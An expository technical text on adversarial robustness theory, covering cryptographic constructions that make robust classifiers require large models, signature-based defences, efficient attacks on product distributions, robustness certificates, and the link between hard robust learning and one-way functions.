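Garg and colleagues' definition of an efficient learner limits only the training time. However, the test that distinguishes generated strings from random ones also runs the trained model on a fresh input. If running the model took exponential time, the test would not be efficient, and its success would not contradict the generator's security. The proof of Theorem 21 therefore also requires the model to make predictions in polynomial time, which the definition does not guarantee.

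Without this condition, the theorem would be false, because a learner could only store a modest number of training examples. For every new input, the model would search for a seed that fits the stored examples and use that seed to compute the label. In the toy case, the model would store the three labelled inputs and search the table again for each prediction.

For a larger example, take λ = 100 and α = 10¹⁰ again, and suppose each input is 1,000 bits long. About 800 examples almost certainly rule out every seed with an error above 10%. A model that stores these examples would have about 800,000 bits instead of more than 5 billion, and training would consist of copying them. But each prediction could require searching through 2¹⁰⁰ seeds.

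In the task with long inputs, a learner could make the model even smaller. It could find P by elimination and then store only the labels that P gives to a fixed list of 140 inputs. The list is the same for every data set, so it doesn't count towards model size, and the model has 140 bits. Those bits almost certainly determine P, but recovering P from them requires a search through the seeds.

Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz describe this loophole in general terms. A learning algorithm can "cheat" by leaving the hard computation to the model it outputs. They close the loophole by requiring the model's running time on each new input to be polynomial as well, which makes the proof of Theorem 21 work. The requirement doesn't disadvantage the unbounded learner, because its model only has to expand a seed. It is also mild for ordinary neural networks, which use each parameter a limited number of times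 per prediction. But the theorem gives no lower bound on model size for a method that runs a long search on every new input.

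## Why robustness can raise the required size further

The hidden string P forces an efficient learner to output a large model even without attacks. Garg and colleagues use the task's second hidden string, Q, to show that robustness can require a still larger model. Q has β bits, which matter only under attack.

### Two copies of one message

Each input now contains a random message m twice. The first copy is in the clear. To make the second, the data source encodes m with a Reed–Solomon code and adds a mask, which is a selection of bits from Q. The input also contains two short random strings, u₁ and u₂, from which samplers work out the positions to use in P and Q. With P(u₁) and Q(u₂) for the selected bits, an input and its label are

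x = ( C(u₁), C(u₂), m, Enc(m) + Q(u₂) )

label = inner product of m and P(u₁), modulo 2

Here Enc is the Reed–Solomon code and C is another error-correcting code, which protects u₁ and u₂. The message m has k symbols and its codeword Enc(m) has n. Each symbol has ℓ bits, where ℓ is proportional to log λ. The Reed–Solomon code's rate, R = k/n, must be below 1/3.

An ordinary model reads m from the clear copy and computes the inner product with P(u₁), so it needs P but not Q. A robust model that has Q can work without the clear copy. It subtracts the mask from the second copy, which leaves the codeword plus the attacker's errors, and decodes that to get m. The code corrects up to (n − k)/2 errors, or (1 − R)n/2, and Garg and colleagues set the attacker's budget at exactly that many symbols. The code C corrects even more errors, so the attacker can't hide u₁ or u₂ either.

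A small example uses numbers modulo 11 instead of bits. The message (3, 1) stands for the line 3 + x, and its codeword lists the line's values at x = 1 to 10. This code corrects up to four errors. The attacker replaces the clear copy with two random numbers, say (9, 4), and replaces the masked copy's entries at x = 3 and x = 7.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
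| Codeword of (3, 1) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mask | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Masked copy | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Masked copy after the attack | 0 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| After subtracting the mask | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the ten numbers in the last row lie on the line 3 + x. Any other line meets this one at most once, so it can pass through at most three of the ten numbers, one of these eight and the other two. A model with the mask therefore recovers (3, 1). Without the mask, the numbers in the row above could come from any message, because for each message some mask would produce them.

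An efficient learner can easily find Q. Training examples are unperturbed, so the learner can encode the clear copy of m and subtract it from the masked copy to get the mask. With n = 100 and ℓ = 7, each example gives 700 bits of Q. If Q has a million bits and the sampler picks positions at random, about 20,000 examples reveal all of it. The difficulty is that the model then has to store Q.

### An attack that only adds noise

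Against a model that reads only the clear copy, changing a single symbol of m can be enough to flip the answer. To prove a lower bound on size, however, Garg and colleagues need an attack that works against every model that is much shorter than Q. Their attacker does two things:

1. It replaces all k = Rn symbols of the clear copy with random ones.
2. It picks (1 − 3R)n/2 symbols of the masked copy at random and replaces those with random ones too.

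The total is Rn + (1 − 3R)n/2 = (1 − R)n/2, which is the attacker's whole budget. For n = 100 and R = 0.2, the attacker changes 20 symbols in the clear copy and 20 in the masked copy, 40 in all. The code corrects 40 errors, so a model with Q can correct the 20 in the masked copy and would still be right if all 40 were there. R must be smaller than 1/3 because, at that rate, replacing the clear copy would leave no budget for the second step.

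This attacker is efficient because it only draws random symbols and doesn't need to know P or Q or look at the model. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time would therefore not allow smaller models in this task. However, the perturbation is large by the standards of image classification. With the codes protecting u₁ and u₂ included, an input with n = 100 has at least 286 symbols, and the attacker may change up to about one in seven of them, each by any amount.

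Overwriting m counts as an attack, even though the label depends on m, because robust risk uses the label of the original input. This is reasonable here because the source never produces an input whose two copies disagree, so the formula for the label was never meant for such inputs. One could equally define the label by unmasking and decoding the second copy. That rule gives the same labels on all unperturbed inputs, and no change within the budget alters its output.

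### Why the masked copy looks random to a short model

Suppose first that Q is truly random and the model contains no information about it. The mask then works like a one-time pad, a secret random string used to hide a message, so the masked copy gives no information about m. Because the attacker has already destroyed the clear copy, the model can only guess.

But a short model can still contain some information about Q, and without the noise from the attacker's second step, one well-chosen bit would be enough. The label is the parity of certain bits of m and, because the code is linear, also the parity of certain bits of the codeword. A model that stored the parity of the mask at those positions could subtract it from the parity of the masked copy to get the label. Suppose the parity involves bits from 20 of the 100 symbols. When the attacker randomises 20 symbols, the chance that it misses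 all of those in the parity is below 1.2%. If it hits even one, the parity of the masked copy becomes a uniformly random bit.

The proof extends this to any information about the mask that a short model could contain. The bias of a random string on a parity test (a choice of bits to add up modulo 2) is the difference between the probabilities of an even and an odd result. A truly random string has bias 0 on every test that uses at least one bit. If g bits of a string are known and the rest are random, the bias is 1 on the 2^g tests that use only known bits, counting the empty test, and 0 on all others. More generally, if an N-bit string has min-entropy N − g, the squares of its biases over all tests add up to at most 2^g.

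When two independent strings are added, their biases multiply. So if the noisy codeword has a bias of at most ε on every nonempty test, adding it to the mask reduces the sum of squares over those tests to at most 2^g · ε². It follows that

distance from random ≤ (1/2) · 2^(g/2) · ε

The distance is the largest difference in probability with which any test, however slow, could accept the masked copy and a truly random string.

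The last step is to bound ε. Any k symbols of a random message's codeword are independent and uniformly random, so a test that reads at most k symbols has bias 0. Tests that read more symbols can detect a clean codeword, just as the values of a straight line at x = 1, 2 and 3 always satisfy y₁ + y₃ = 2y₂. But if the attacker has randomised even one of the symbols a test reads, both results are equally likely. If the attacker randomises s symbols, a test that reads more than Rn symbols reads none of the randomised ones with probability at most (1 − R)^s, so ε is at most (1 − R)^s.

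For example, let n be 1,000, R be 0.2 and ℓ be 10. The mask then has 10,000 bits, the attacker randomises 200 symbols of the masked copy, and ε is at most 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If the model leaves the mask 60 bits short of full min-entropy, the distance from random is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. At 132 bits short, the bound exceeds 1 and is no longer useful. So the proof works only if the model has very little information about a typical mask, here no more than about 1% of its bits.

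The inequality is a version of a lemma from Dodis and Smith (2005), in *Correcting Errors Without Leaking Partial Information*. They considered two people who hold slightly different copies of a secret string, such as two readings of the same fingerprint. One person adds a random codeword to their copy and sends the sum, which lets the other correct the differences. Dodis and Smith wanted the sum to reveal nothing useful to an eavesdropper. They faced the same difficulty, because a linear code with fewer codewords than possible strings always has tests on which its bias is 1. They solved it by choosing the code at random from a large family. In the learning task the code is fixed, and the attacker's noise overcomes the difficulty instead.

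The published proof shows that the attacked input looks random on its own, but not that it looks random to someone who knows the label, which is also needed because the label depends on m. The same method can fill this gap. Knowing the label fixes one parity of m, which biases the tests of the codeword that compute this parity. If P is random, then for large ℓ these tests almost always read nearly k symbols or more, so the noise hides this bias as well. P comes from a generator, but an efficient learner and attacker can't produce a detectable difference between that P and a random one.

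### The bound for efficient learners

Theorem 22 of Garg and colleagues states that, for some constant c, no efficient learner whose models have cβ/log λ bits can get its robust risk below 1/3 if the attacker may change (1 − R)n/2 symbols.

The proof begins with a truly random Q. A model of cβ/log λ bits leaves Q with nearly all of its min-entropy, and the sampler preserves this in the mask with a small further loss. The mask has nℓ bits, and its min-entropy is at most 3cnℓ/log λ below the maximum. This bound is proportional to n because ℓ is proportional to log λ. The logarithm of 1/ε is also proportional to n, so if c is small enough, the noise hides all the information the model contains about the mask.

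The theorem has a factor of log λ because the noise can compensate for a number of known bits proportional to n, but the mask contains nℓ bits, so the model may contain only a fraction of order 1/ℓ of them. Garg and colleagues give the required size as proportional to β in the informal summary at the start of their paper, but the theorem proves a slightly smaller bound. Since β can be any polynomial larger than α, choosing a slightly higher power of λ for β makes up for the difference, but the factor matters for worked examples.

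For efficient learners, the generator argument used for P extends the bound to a Q generated from a λ-bit seed. Here the tester must also attack the fresh input before checking the model's answer. The proof requires this attack to be efficient, because a successful learner contradicts the generator's security only if the whole test runs in polynomial time.

The model must also predict in polynomial time, as in Theorem 21. Otherwise it could store only the 700 bits of Q from a single training example and search for the seed at every prediction.

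No such bound applies to an unbounded learner, which can find both seeds during training and output a robust model of 2λ bits.

### The sizes side by side

The table uses λ = 100, α = λ² = 10,000 and β = λ³ = 1,000,000. The middle column gives a model size with which each learner can succeed. The last column shows the lower-bound formulas evaluated at the same values. The formula for Theorem 22 also needs a value for c, and with R = 0.2 and ℓ = log λ, the proof works for any c below about 0.043.

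| Learner | Size that is enough, in bits | Lower bound from the formulas, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, robust | 2λ = 200 | Not given |
| Efficient, ordinary | α = 10,000 | α/2 = 5,000 |
| Efficient, robust | α + β = 1,010,000 | cβ/log λ, about 6,500 |

The known robust model for an efficient learner is 101 times as large as that learner's ordinary model, and about 5,000 times as large as the unbounded learner's robust model. For the unbounded learner, robustness at most doubles the model's size, from λ to 2λ.

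At this scale, the lower bounds are too weak to show that a robust model must be larger than an ordinary one. The lower bound for the robust learner is 6,500 bits, and 10,000 bits are enough for the ordinary learner. With these choices of α and β, the robust lower bound exceeds α only when λ is above about 175. At λ = 1,000, it is about 4.3 million bits, while an ordinary model needs at most 1 million.

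With higher powers, the logarithm and the small constant hardly matter. Garg and colleagues use, for example, α = λ⁵ and β = λ¹⁰. At λ = 100, the formula for the robust learner gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ bits, about 65 million times as many as the ordinary model needs. The ratio can grow like any chosen power of λ. But a model of β bits would take up 12.5 million terabytes, so "efficient" again only means polynomial.

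### Large models that are not necessary in principle

Most results that link robustness to size concern what a small model can represent. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any N training points, where differently labelled points are at least ε apart, and keep its answer constant within a distance μ of each point. When μ/ε is small, a robust fit needs no more parameters than an ordinary one, which is about √N up to logarithmic factors. The required number of parameters grows as μ/ε increases.

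Robustness on new inputs can require a far larger network. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a setting in which a network of moderate size can classify unperturbed data perfectly, but a robust network must be exponentially large. More computing time wouldn't help a learner in that setting, because no small robust network exists.

In the task with two copies, by contrast, a small robust model exists and is quick to use. Garg and colleagues describe their result as extending the law of robustness to learners with limited computation. But that law constrains every learner, whereas in this task 200 bits are enough for a learner with unlimited computation.

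Garg and colleagues' theorem shows that such tasks exist if one-way functions do, but they leave open whether any given real task is one of them. They suggest that limited computation might explain why small classes of networks, such as those with two layers, reach lower robust accuracy than larger models in cases where the small networks' limited ability to represent a good solution doesn't fully account for the gap. For photographs, this explanation would require something like Q, meaning a large amount of information that a model needs only under attack and that has a short description no efficient learner can find.

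## When the attacker's computation is limited too

The attack in the previous section only adds random noise, so limiting the attacker to polynomial time doesn't help the defender there. The limit might help in other tasks, because robust risk includes harmful neighbours that nobody could find, and a model may need extra size to protect against those. An attack does damage only if someone can carry it out, and cryptographers accept the same standard for encryption. A short key can protect a long message from every efficient eavesdropper, though not from one with unlimited time.

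### Inputs that carry a signature

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used digital signatures to build classifiers that only an attacker with unlimited computation can defeat. In the simplest version, each input contains a random bit b, a signature on b and the verification key, and the label is b. To change the answer, the attacker has to flip b and forge a valid signature on the new bit, which no efficient attacker can do.

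The attacker could try to replace the verification key with one whose signing key they know. The data source therefore encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than their budget allows.

The 2019 construction works for any classification task and any classifier h for that task. To produce an example, the source does the following:

1. It draws an input x and its label from the original task.
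2. It generates a new signing key and verification key.
3. It signs x and outputs x, the signature and the encoded verification key.

The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It answers h(x) if the signature is valid and reports tampering otherwise. The source uses new keys for every input because, with a single pair, the learner would need to receive the verification key separately from the data, and nobody without the signing key could generate more examples.

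For instance, suppose h errs on 1% of unperturbed inputs, but 90% of inputs have a harmful neighbour within 10 bit flips. Suppose also that the signature has 300 bits and the error-correcting code for the key corrects 10,000 errors. An efficient attacker with 10,000 flips may rewrite x completely but can't sign the result, so the error stays at 1% plus a negligible amount. An unbounded attacker changes x with 10 flips, searches for a valid signature on the new x, and writes it with at most 300 more flips. So 310 flips are enough to raise the error to 90%.

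This contrast depends on short signatures. Garg and colleagues obtain them by assuming that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption than that one-way functions exist.

The construction can also help with tasks that no efficient learner can learn robustly. In Degwekar and colleagues' task with a pseudorandom function, an efficient learner can only read the label bit, and the attacker can erase that bit with one flip. If the source signs the whole input, an efficient attacker can no longer change the label bit without detection. A classifier that checks the signature and then reads the label bit is therefore safe against efficient attackers, but every efficient learner still fails against unbounded ones.

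### Reporting tampering or always answering

A report of tampering counts as an error if the input is unchanged and as a failed attack if the input was changed. But an attacker can still make the classifier withhold its answer by flipping a single bit of x. A mail server might be able to ask for the message again, but a car reading a traffic sign has to act on some answer.

The 2019 paper therefore gives a second task in which the classifier always answers. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and n copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

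The attacker may flip a fixed fraction of n bits, few enough for the codes to correct. To change the classifier's output from 1 to 0, the attacker would have to damage all n copies, which takes more flips than allowed. To change it from 0 to 1, they would have to forge a signature. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge one and write it over a single copy, which makes the classifier wrong on every input with label 0, or half of all inputs.

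However, the two attackers fare differently here because of the choice of classifier. A classifier that answered 1 only when most of the copies were valid would also resist an unbounded attacker with the same budget, because the budget is below n/2 and changing a copy takes at least one flip. That classifier is no larger than the first, so the task gives no reason to think that robustness against unbounded attackers requires a larger model.

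### What follows if the two attackers differ

Signatures require one-way functions, and Garg and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any other method of protecting a classifier from efficient attackers also requires a hardness assumption. Suppose that a model's robust risk is 1% against efficient attackers and 50% against unbounded ones, and that training the model, sampling the data and checking distances are all efficient. One can then generate hard puzzles as follows.

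Given a trained model and a newly drawn input, we can write a logical formula whose solutions are the changes within the attacker's budget that make the model err. Half of these formulas have a solution, but an efficient solver finds one at most 1% of the time, because it could otherwise be used as an efficient attacker that succeeds more than 1% of the time. We can then combine many formulas into one puzzle that asks for solutions to about a quarter of them. Such a puzzle almost always has a solution, but efficient solvers still fail noticeably often. Asking for solutions to many of these puzzles at once makes an efficient solver's chance of success negligible.

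So a gap between efficient and unbounded attackers implies that some problems in NP are hard on average, and therefore that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient attacker could find harmful changes whenever they existed. The paper leaves open whether such a gap also implies one-way functions. A one-way function lets someone generate a hard puzzle together with its solution, whereas the procedure above generates puzzles without their solutions.

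### A task that needs a large model only against unbounded attackers

Their 2022 paper uses signatures to show that limiting the attacker can reduce model size. Garg and colleagues give the classifier two ways to find the label b. One is a signature σ on b, and the other is a hidden string P of α bits. With K for the verification key, an input and its label are

x = ( C(u), C(v), C(K), Enc(b, σ), C(b + inner product of v and P(u)) )

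label = b

As before, a sampler uses the short random string u to select n bits of P, written P(u), and v is a random n-bit string. The inner product and the sum are modulo 2. Enc is a Reed–Solomon code with n symbols and rate R below 1/4, and C stands for codes that can withstand the attacker's whole budget.

A model that contains P can compute the inner product and subtract it from the last part of the input to get b. It doesn't need the signature, so no attacker within the budget can cause it to make an error. Without this second way to get b, an unbounded attacker could make inputs with labels 0 and 1 look the same, and no classifier of any size could do better than guessing the original label.

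A model without P has to rely on the signature. If b and σ were not encoded, an efficient attacker could destroy the signature, and the model could only report tampering. An ordinary error-correcting decoder would prevent this, but only up to (1 − R)n/2 errors. Within that limit, it would also recover b after an attack with unlimited computation, so the model would not need P. The construction therefore needs an attack budget at which ordinary decoding fails but the original message is still recoverable in some form.

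List decoding makes this possible. A list decoder returns every message whose codeword differs from the received string in at most a given number of places. Guruswami and Sudan showed in 1998 how to do this efficiently for Reed–Solomon codes with up to (1 − √R)n errors, which is the attacker's budget here. At R = 0.2, that is 55% of the symbols, compared with 40% for ordinary decoding.

### A small example of list decoding

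The code from the previous section encodes two numbers as ten points on a line, modulo 11, so the message (b, σ) becomes the line b + σx. Suppose that, for a given verification key, the valid signature on 0 is 4 and on 1 is 7. The original input has b = 0, and an unbounded attacker has found the signature on 1. The attacker replaces every second symbol with the symbol at the same position in the codeword for (1, 7).

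| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword of (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Codeword of (1, 7) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| After the attack | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Ordinary decoding corrects only four errors in this code, and the attacker has overwritten five symbols. A list decoder for five errors looks for lines that pass through at least five of the ten points in the last row. Both codewords qualify, and any other line meets each of them at most once, so it passes through at most two of the points. The list is therefore (0, 4) and (1, 7), and both signatures are valid. An attacker who started from (1, 7) and overwrote the odd positions would have produced the same row, so it's impossible to tell from the row which message was the original.

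The decoder doesn't have to test every line. A polynomial in x and y of degree at most 4 has 15 coefficients, and requiring it to be zero at ten points gives only ten linear equations, so some nonzero polynomial satisfies them all. On a line through five of the points, this polynomial has degree at most 4 but five zeros, so it is zero on the whole line. The line's equation is therefore a factor of the polynomial, and the decoder can factor such polynomials efficiently.

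An efficient attacker doesn't know that the signature on 1 is 7. If they guess 5 and mix in half of the codeword of (1, 5), the decoder lists (0, 4) and (1, 5), and verification rejects (1, 5). A guess could succeed here because there are only eleven possible signatures, but real signatures are long enough to make that chance negligible.

### Why a model with no learned bits suffices

Theorem 28 in the 2022 paper describes a learner that ignores its training data and always outputs the same classifier. Given an input, the classifier does the following:

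1. It decodes C(K) to recover the verification key.
2. It list-decodes the fourth part of the input to get candidate pairs of a bit and a signature.
3. It checks the signatures and outputs a bit that has a valid one.

The attacker can't change more than (1 − √R)n symbols, so the original pair is always on the list. The classifier can therefore be wrong only if the list also contains a valid signature on the opposite bit.

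Suppose some efficient attacker could achieve this with more than negligible probability. A forger who had the verification key and one signed bit could build a complete input around them and run the attacker on it. The forger could then list-decode the result to obtain a signature on the opposite bit, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. So the robust risk against efficient attackers is negligible.

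The classifier is the same for every data set, so its model size is zero bits, even though it contains a list decoder and a signature verifier. The learner needs no examples in this task because its designer already knew the format of the inputs.

### Why unbounded attackers force the model to be large

According to Theorem 29, no learner whose models have α/2 bits can get robust risk below 1/3 against unbounded attackers. By the earlier min-entropy argument, such a model contains too little information about P to predict the inner product, so the last part of the input looks like a random bit and doesn't help to find b.

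The attacker then finds a valid signature on 1 − b by exhaustive search and encodes it together with 1 − b. They pick half of the n positions at random and overwrite those symbols of the original codeword with the corresponding symbols from the new one. This changes at most n/2 symbols, which is within the budget because R is below 1/4.

The half that the attacker leaves alone is also a random half. The mixed string therefore has the same distribution whether the original bit was 0 or 1. The other parts of the input don't reveal b either, so a model of α/2 bits has an error of about 1/2.

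The lower bound also applies to learners with unlimited time, because P is truly random and has no short seed to find. Conversely, α bits are enough even for an efficient learner, since each training example gives one linear equation about P. So model size here depends little on limits to the learner's computation and heavily on limits to the attacker's. With α = 10¹⁰, a model needs more than 5 billion bits to be robust against unbounded attackers and none to be robust against efficient ones.

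### Tasks where efficient attackers succeed anyway

Limiting the attacker doesn't always help. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied product distributions, in which the coordinates of an input are independent of one another. They measured changes by Hamming distance. For any classifier with an ordinary risk of μ on n coordinates, they gave an efficient attack that raises the error to any chosen ρ below 1. On average it changes at most

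(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. If μ is constant, this is proportional to √n.

For example, suppose each input is 10,000 fair coin flips and a classifier errs when at least 5,100 are heads. That happens for about 2.3% of inputs. A typical input has about 5,000 heads, so changing 100 tails to heads is enough to cause an error, and about 216 changes are enough for 99% of inputs. The attack in the 2018 paper achieves something similar without knowing what the classifier's errors have in common.

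The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each step, it tries many random completions of the remaining coordinates to estimate the chance that the input will end up misclassified. If some value of the next coordinate would raise this chance by at least a threshold τ, the attacker sets the coordinate to that value. If the actual value would lower the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the value that gives the highest chance. Otherwise the attacker leaves the coordinate unchanged.

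The chance starts at μ and ends at either 0 or 1. Each coordinate the attacker leaves alone changes it by at most about τ, and on average these changes don't lower it. Over n coordinates, they typically add up to no more than about τ√n. If τ is somewhat below μ/√n, they rarely bring the chance down to 0, so it almost always ends at 1. Each replacement raises the chance by about τ or more, so the attacker makes at most around 1/τ replacements.

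The first version performs poorly against accurate classifiers. With a million coordinates and an ordinary risk of 1%, the formula implies that the attack may need 460,000 changes to reach an error of 99%. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved the attack by comparing ratios instead of differences. A single coordinate can reduce an already tiny chance of error to zero without crossing a fixed threshold on the difference, but a threshold on the ratio detects the drop. An idealised version with exact probabilities makes at most √(2n · ln(1/μ)) changes on average, or about 3,000 in this example. They proved that an efficient version matches this rate up to constants, even when the ordinary risk is as small as 1/n.

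Here too, "efficient" means only that the attack runs in polynomial time. The running time bound proved in 2018 grows like n¹², where n is the number of coordinates, which is 10³⁶ for a thousand coordinates. The attacks also require that the model already makes some errors on unchanged inputs and that the attacker can look up true labels. Both papers compare the model's answer on a changed input with the true label of that input, whereas Garg and colleagues compare it with the label of the original input.

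These results are consistent with those for the signature tasks. In a product distribution, every combination of possible coordinate values is a possible input, so a classifier can't recognise tampering. In the signature tasks, the parts of an input depend on one another so strongly that almost no string is a possible input, and an efficient attacker can't hide its changes.

Product distributions are a poor model of photographs for a similar reason. If two classes are about equally common in a product distribution, the same attack can change the true labels of most inputs in one class. With a million coordinates, this takes a few thousand changes. But people can still recognise a cat in a million-pixel photograph after a few thousand pixels are changed. Etesami and colleagues note that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

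### Signatures on real data

Photographs don't come with signatures that a classifier could check, and the 2019 paper leaves open whether computational robustness is possible for natural problems such as image classification. The closest practical equivalent is signed provenance, where a camera or publisher signs a file so others can verify its origin. This resembles the single-key version that the 2019 paper rejected, since the verification key comes from a trusted source outside the input. For an ordinary file, the key has to come from outside because someone who can alter the file can usually replace a key stored inside it.

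A signature of this kind can stop an attacker from altering a file between the camera and the classifier, but it doesn't protect against a sticker on a traffic sign, because the camera would attach a valid signature to its picture of the altered sign. An exact signature also becomes invalid when someone compresses or resizes the picture. If the classifier accepts unsigned pictures as well, the attacker can remove the signature. Checking provenance therefore restricts which inputs reach the classifier without making the classifier itself more robust.

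### What tests and certificates measure

Developers usually test robustness by attacking a model, which covers only the attacks they try. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which researchers break a defence with a new attack and then design another defence against that attack. A certificate instead guarantees that changing an input by up to a certain distance won't alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses to find the change.

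Randomised smoothing is one way to compute such a certificate. The classifier adds normal noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s, the leading class has a probability of at least p and every other class has at most q, then no change shorter than

(s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

alters the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, p = 90% and q = 10%, this distance is about 0.64. The guarantee covers unbounded attackers, with a small chance of error because p and q are estimates. But Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether someone had already tampered with the input. An adversarial example can have a certificate too.

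Tests and certificates together bound the risk from efficient attackers. Suppose that practical attacks succeed on 45% of test inputs, and that another 30% have a correct answer and a certificate for the whole budget. Apart from sampling error, this risk is then between 45% and 70%. The remaining 25% could be inputs with harmful neighbours that are too hard to find, inputs with harmful neighbours that better attacks would find, or safe inputs that lack a certificate.

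Failed attacks can be misleading, because a different efficient attack may still succeed. Etesami and colleagues proved that some simple kinds of attack can need exponentially many queries on product distributions where their own attack succeeds. These include attacks that choose all their queries in advance and attacks that query only inputs within the allowed distance. The result covers only attackers who can ask whether an input is misclassified and nothing more, so it doesn't apply to attacks that use the model's gradients.

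The 2019 paper suggests developing certificates that cover only efficient attackers, because these might guarantee larger distances than current certificates. Such a certificate would probably have to rest on a hardness assumption, because an unconditional proof that a model is substantially safer against efficient attackers than against unbounded ones would, under the conditions given earlier, also prove that P differs from NP. The certificate would also have to state a concrete limit, such as the number of steps the attacker may take, because "polynomial time" has no meaning for a single network of fixed size.

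## Whether natural tasks contain cryptographic hardness

Each of the size gaps described so far comes from a task in which someone deliberately hid a string, and ordinary photographs contain no such string. Bubeck and colleagues nevertheless suggested in 2018 that real adversarial examples might come from inherent computational hardness. Degwekar and colleagues doubt this. They proved that any task on which efficient robust learning fails in a certain strong sense yields a one-way function, and they would find it very surprising if natural image tasks could be used for cryptography in this way.

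### From a hard task to a one-way function

The constructions start from a one-way function and end with a task that is hard to learn robustly. The theorem of Degwekar and colleagues goes in the opposite direction. Take two classes of inputs and suppose that two things are true:

1. Some classifier, however slow, is right on at least 90% of the inputs in each class, whatever change an attacker makes within the budget.
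2. A single efficient attacker can change inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier is right more than 60% of the time.

Then one-way functions exist.

The proof uses two attacked distributions, one for each class, produced by drawing inputs from the class and running the attacker on them. The slow classifier outputs "class 1" on at least 90% of attacked inputs from class 1 and at most 10% of those from class 0. This gap of at least 0.8 means that the two distributions are statistically far apart. For an efficient test, the gap between its acceptance rates on the two distributions is at most 0.2, because a larger gap would give a classifier with accuracy above 60%.

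Any two such distributions that can be sampled efficiently yield a one-way function. The function takes a random bit b and the random bits that the data source and the attacker use, and outputs an attacked input from class b. It is easy to compute, and anyone who could invert it efficiently could recover b and so would have an efficient classifier.

However, if the two distributions overlap, some outputs can come from either value of b, and an inverter might always return a preimage with the wrong b. If the inverter instead returns a random preimage, and an output comes from class 1 with probability p, the preimage has the right b with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over all outputs, this is at least (1 + 0.8²)/2 = 0.82, which is more than any efficient algorithm can achieve here. So no efficient algorithm can find nearly random preimages, and Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 how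 to turn any function with this property into an ordinary one-way function.

A learner also sees training examples, so the full function must output those too. For example, in the task with a pseudorandom function, it takes the key, the strings x and the bit b, and outputs a labelled training set and one input whose label bit the attacker has erased. Such a function can't be hard to invert just because data is scarce. If the source uses ℓ random bits to choose the task, there are at most 2^ℓ tasks, so by the bound for finite families, a learner with unlimited computation can succeed with a number of examples proportional to ℓ.

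### What the theorem assumes

The data source and the attacker both have to be efficient, since otherwise the function would not be easy to compute. The theorem doesn't cover the task built from a fixed hard function g, because no efficient process can produce that task's examples. If the theorem covered it, it would prove that one-way functions exist and that P differs from NP, since the task's hardness needs no unproved assumption. Photographs probably can be produced efficiently, since image generators make convincing ones in seconds and a fast enough computer could presumably simulate a camera pointed at a cat.

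A single attacker that defeats every efficient learner is harder to find. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradients of the particular model, so each classifier faces a different attack. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether the hardness of resisting such tailored attackers implies that one-way functions exist. A standard argument from game theory shows that, for every time limit T, one attacker can fool all classifiers that run in time T. But this attacker may need more time than T, perhaps T². The function built from it would then take longer to compute than the inverters it resists are allowed to run, so it would be useless for cryptography.

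The exact figures of 90% and 60% matter less, because the proof works whenever the square of the slow classifier's difference (0.8 above) exceeds the difference that efficient tests can achieve. If people are right on 95% of attacked pictures in each class, their difference is 0.9, and its square is 0.81. The theorem then applies to any efficient attacker that keeps every efficient learner below 90.5% accuracy. No experiment can establish this condition, because it also covers learners that nobody has invented yet.

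The theorem also requires that learners fail at every polynomial running time, so it does not cover tasks that can be learned in polynomial time, however slowly. For example, a CIFAR-10 picture consists of d = 3,072 numbers. If robust training on such pictures took d³ times as long as ordinary training, a network that takes one minute to train ordinarily would take about 55,000 years to train robustly. Robust training would then be impossible in practice for purely computational reasons, but this would not imply that one-way functions exist.

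### Could pictures supply cryptography?

Degwekar and colleagues offer what they call an optimistic interpretation, in which a natural task that has a robust classifier probably also has an efficient algorithm for learning one, and researchers just haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

Part of their case is that some hard tasks would yield even more than one-way functions. Suppose a learner can generate new examples of both classes, as image generators can for cats and dogs. To send a bit, someone generates a picture of a cat for 0 or a dog for 1, then runs the attacker on it. The recipient uses the robust classifier to read the bit, while an efficient eavesdropper can do little better than guess. This is close to public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Cryptographers know how to build it from only a few kinds of problem, mostly in number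 theory, lattices and codes, so it would be surprising if telling cats from dogs were another.

Degwekar and colleagues point out that the scheme is incomplete. In some tasks, including the one with a pseudorandom function, the sender cannot generate new examples. The recipient also has to create the task together with its robust classifier, which may be impossible for a natural task. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, anyone who looks at the picture can also read the message.

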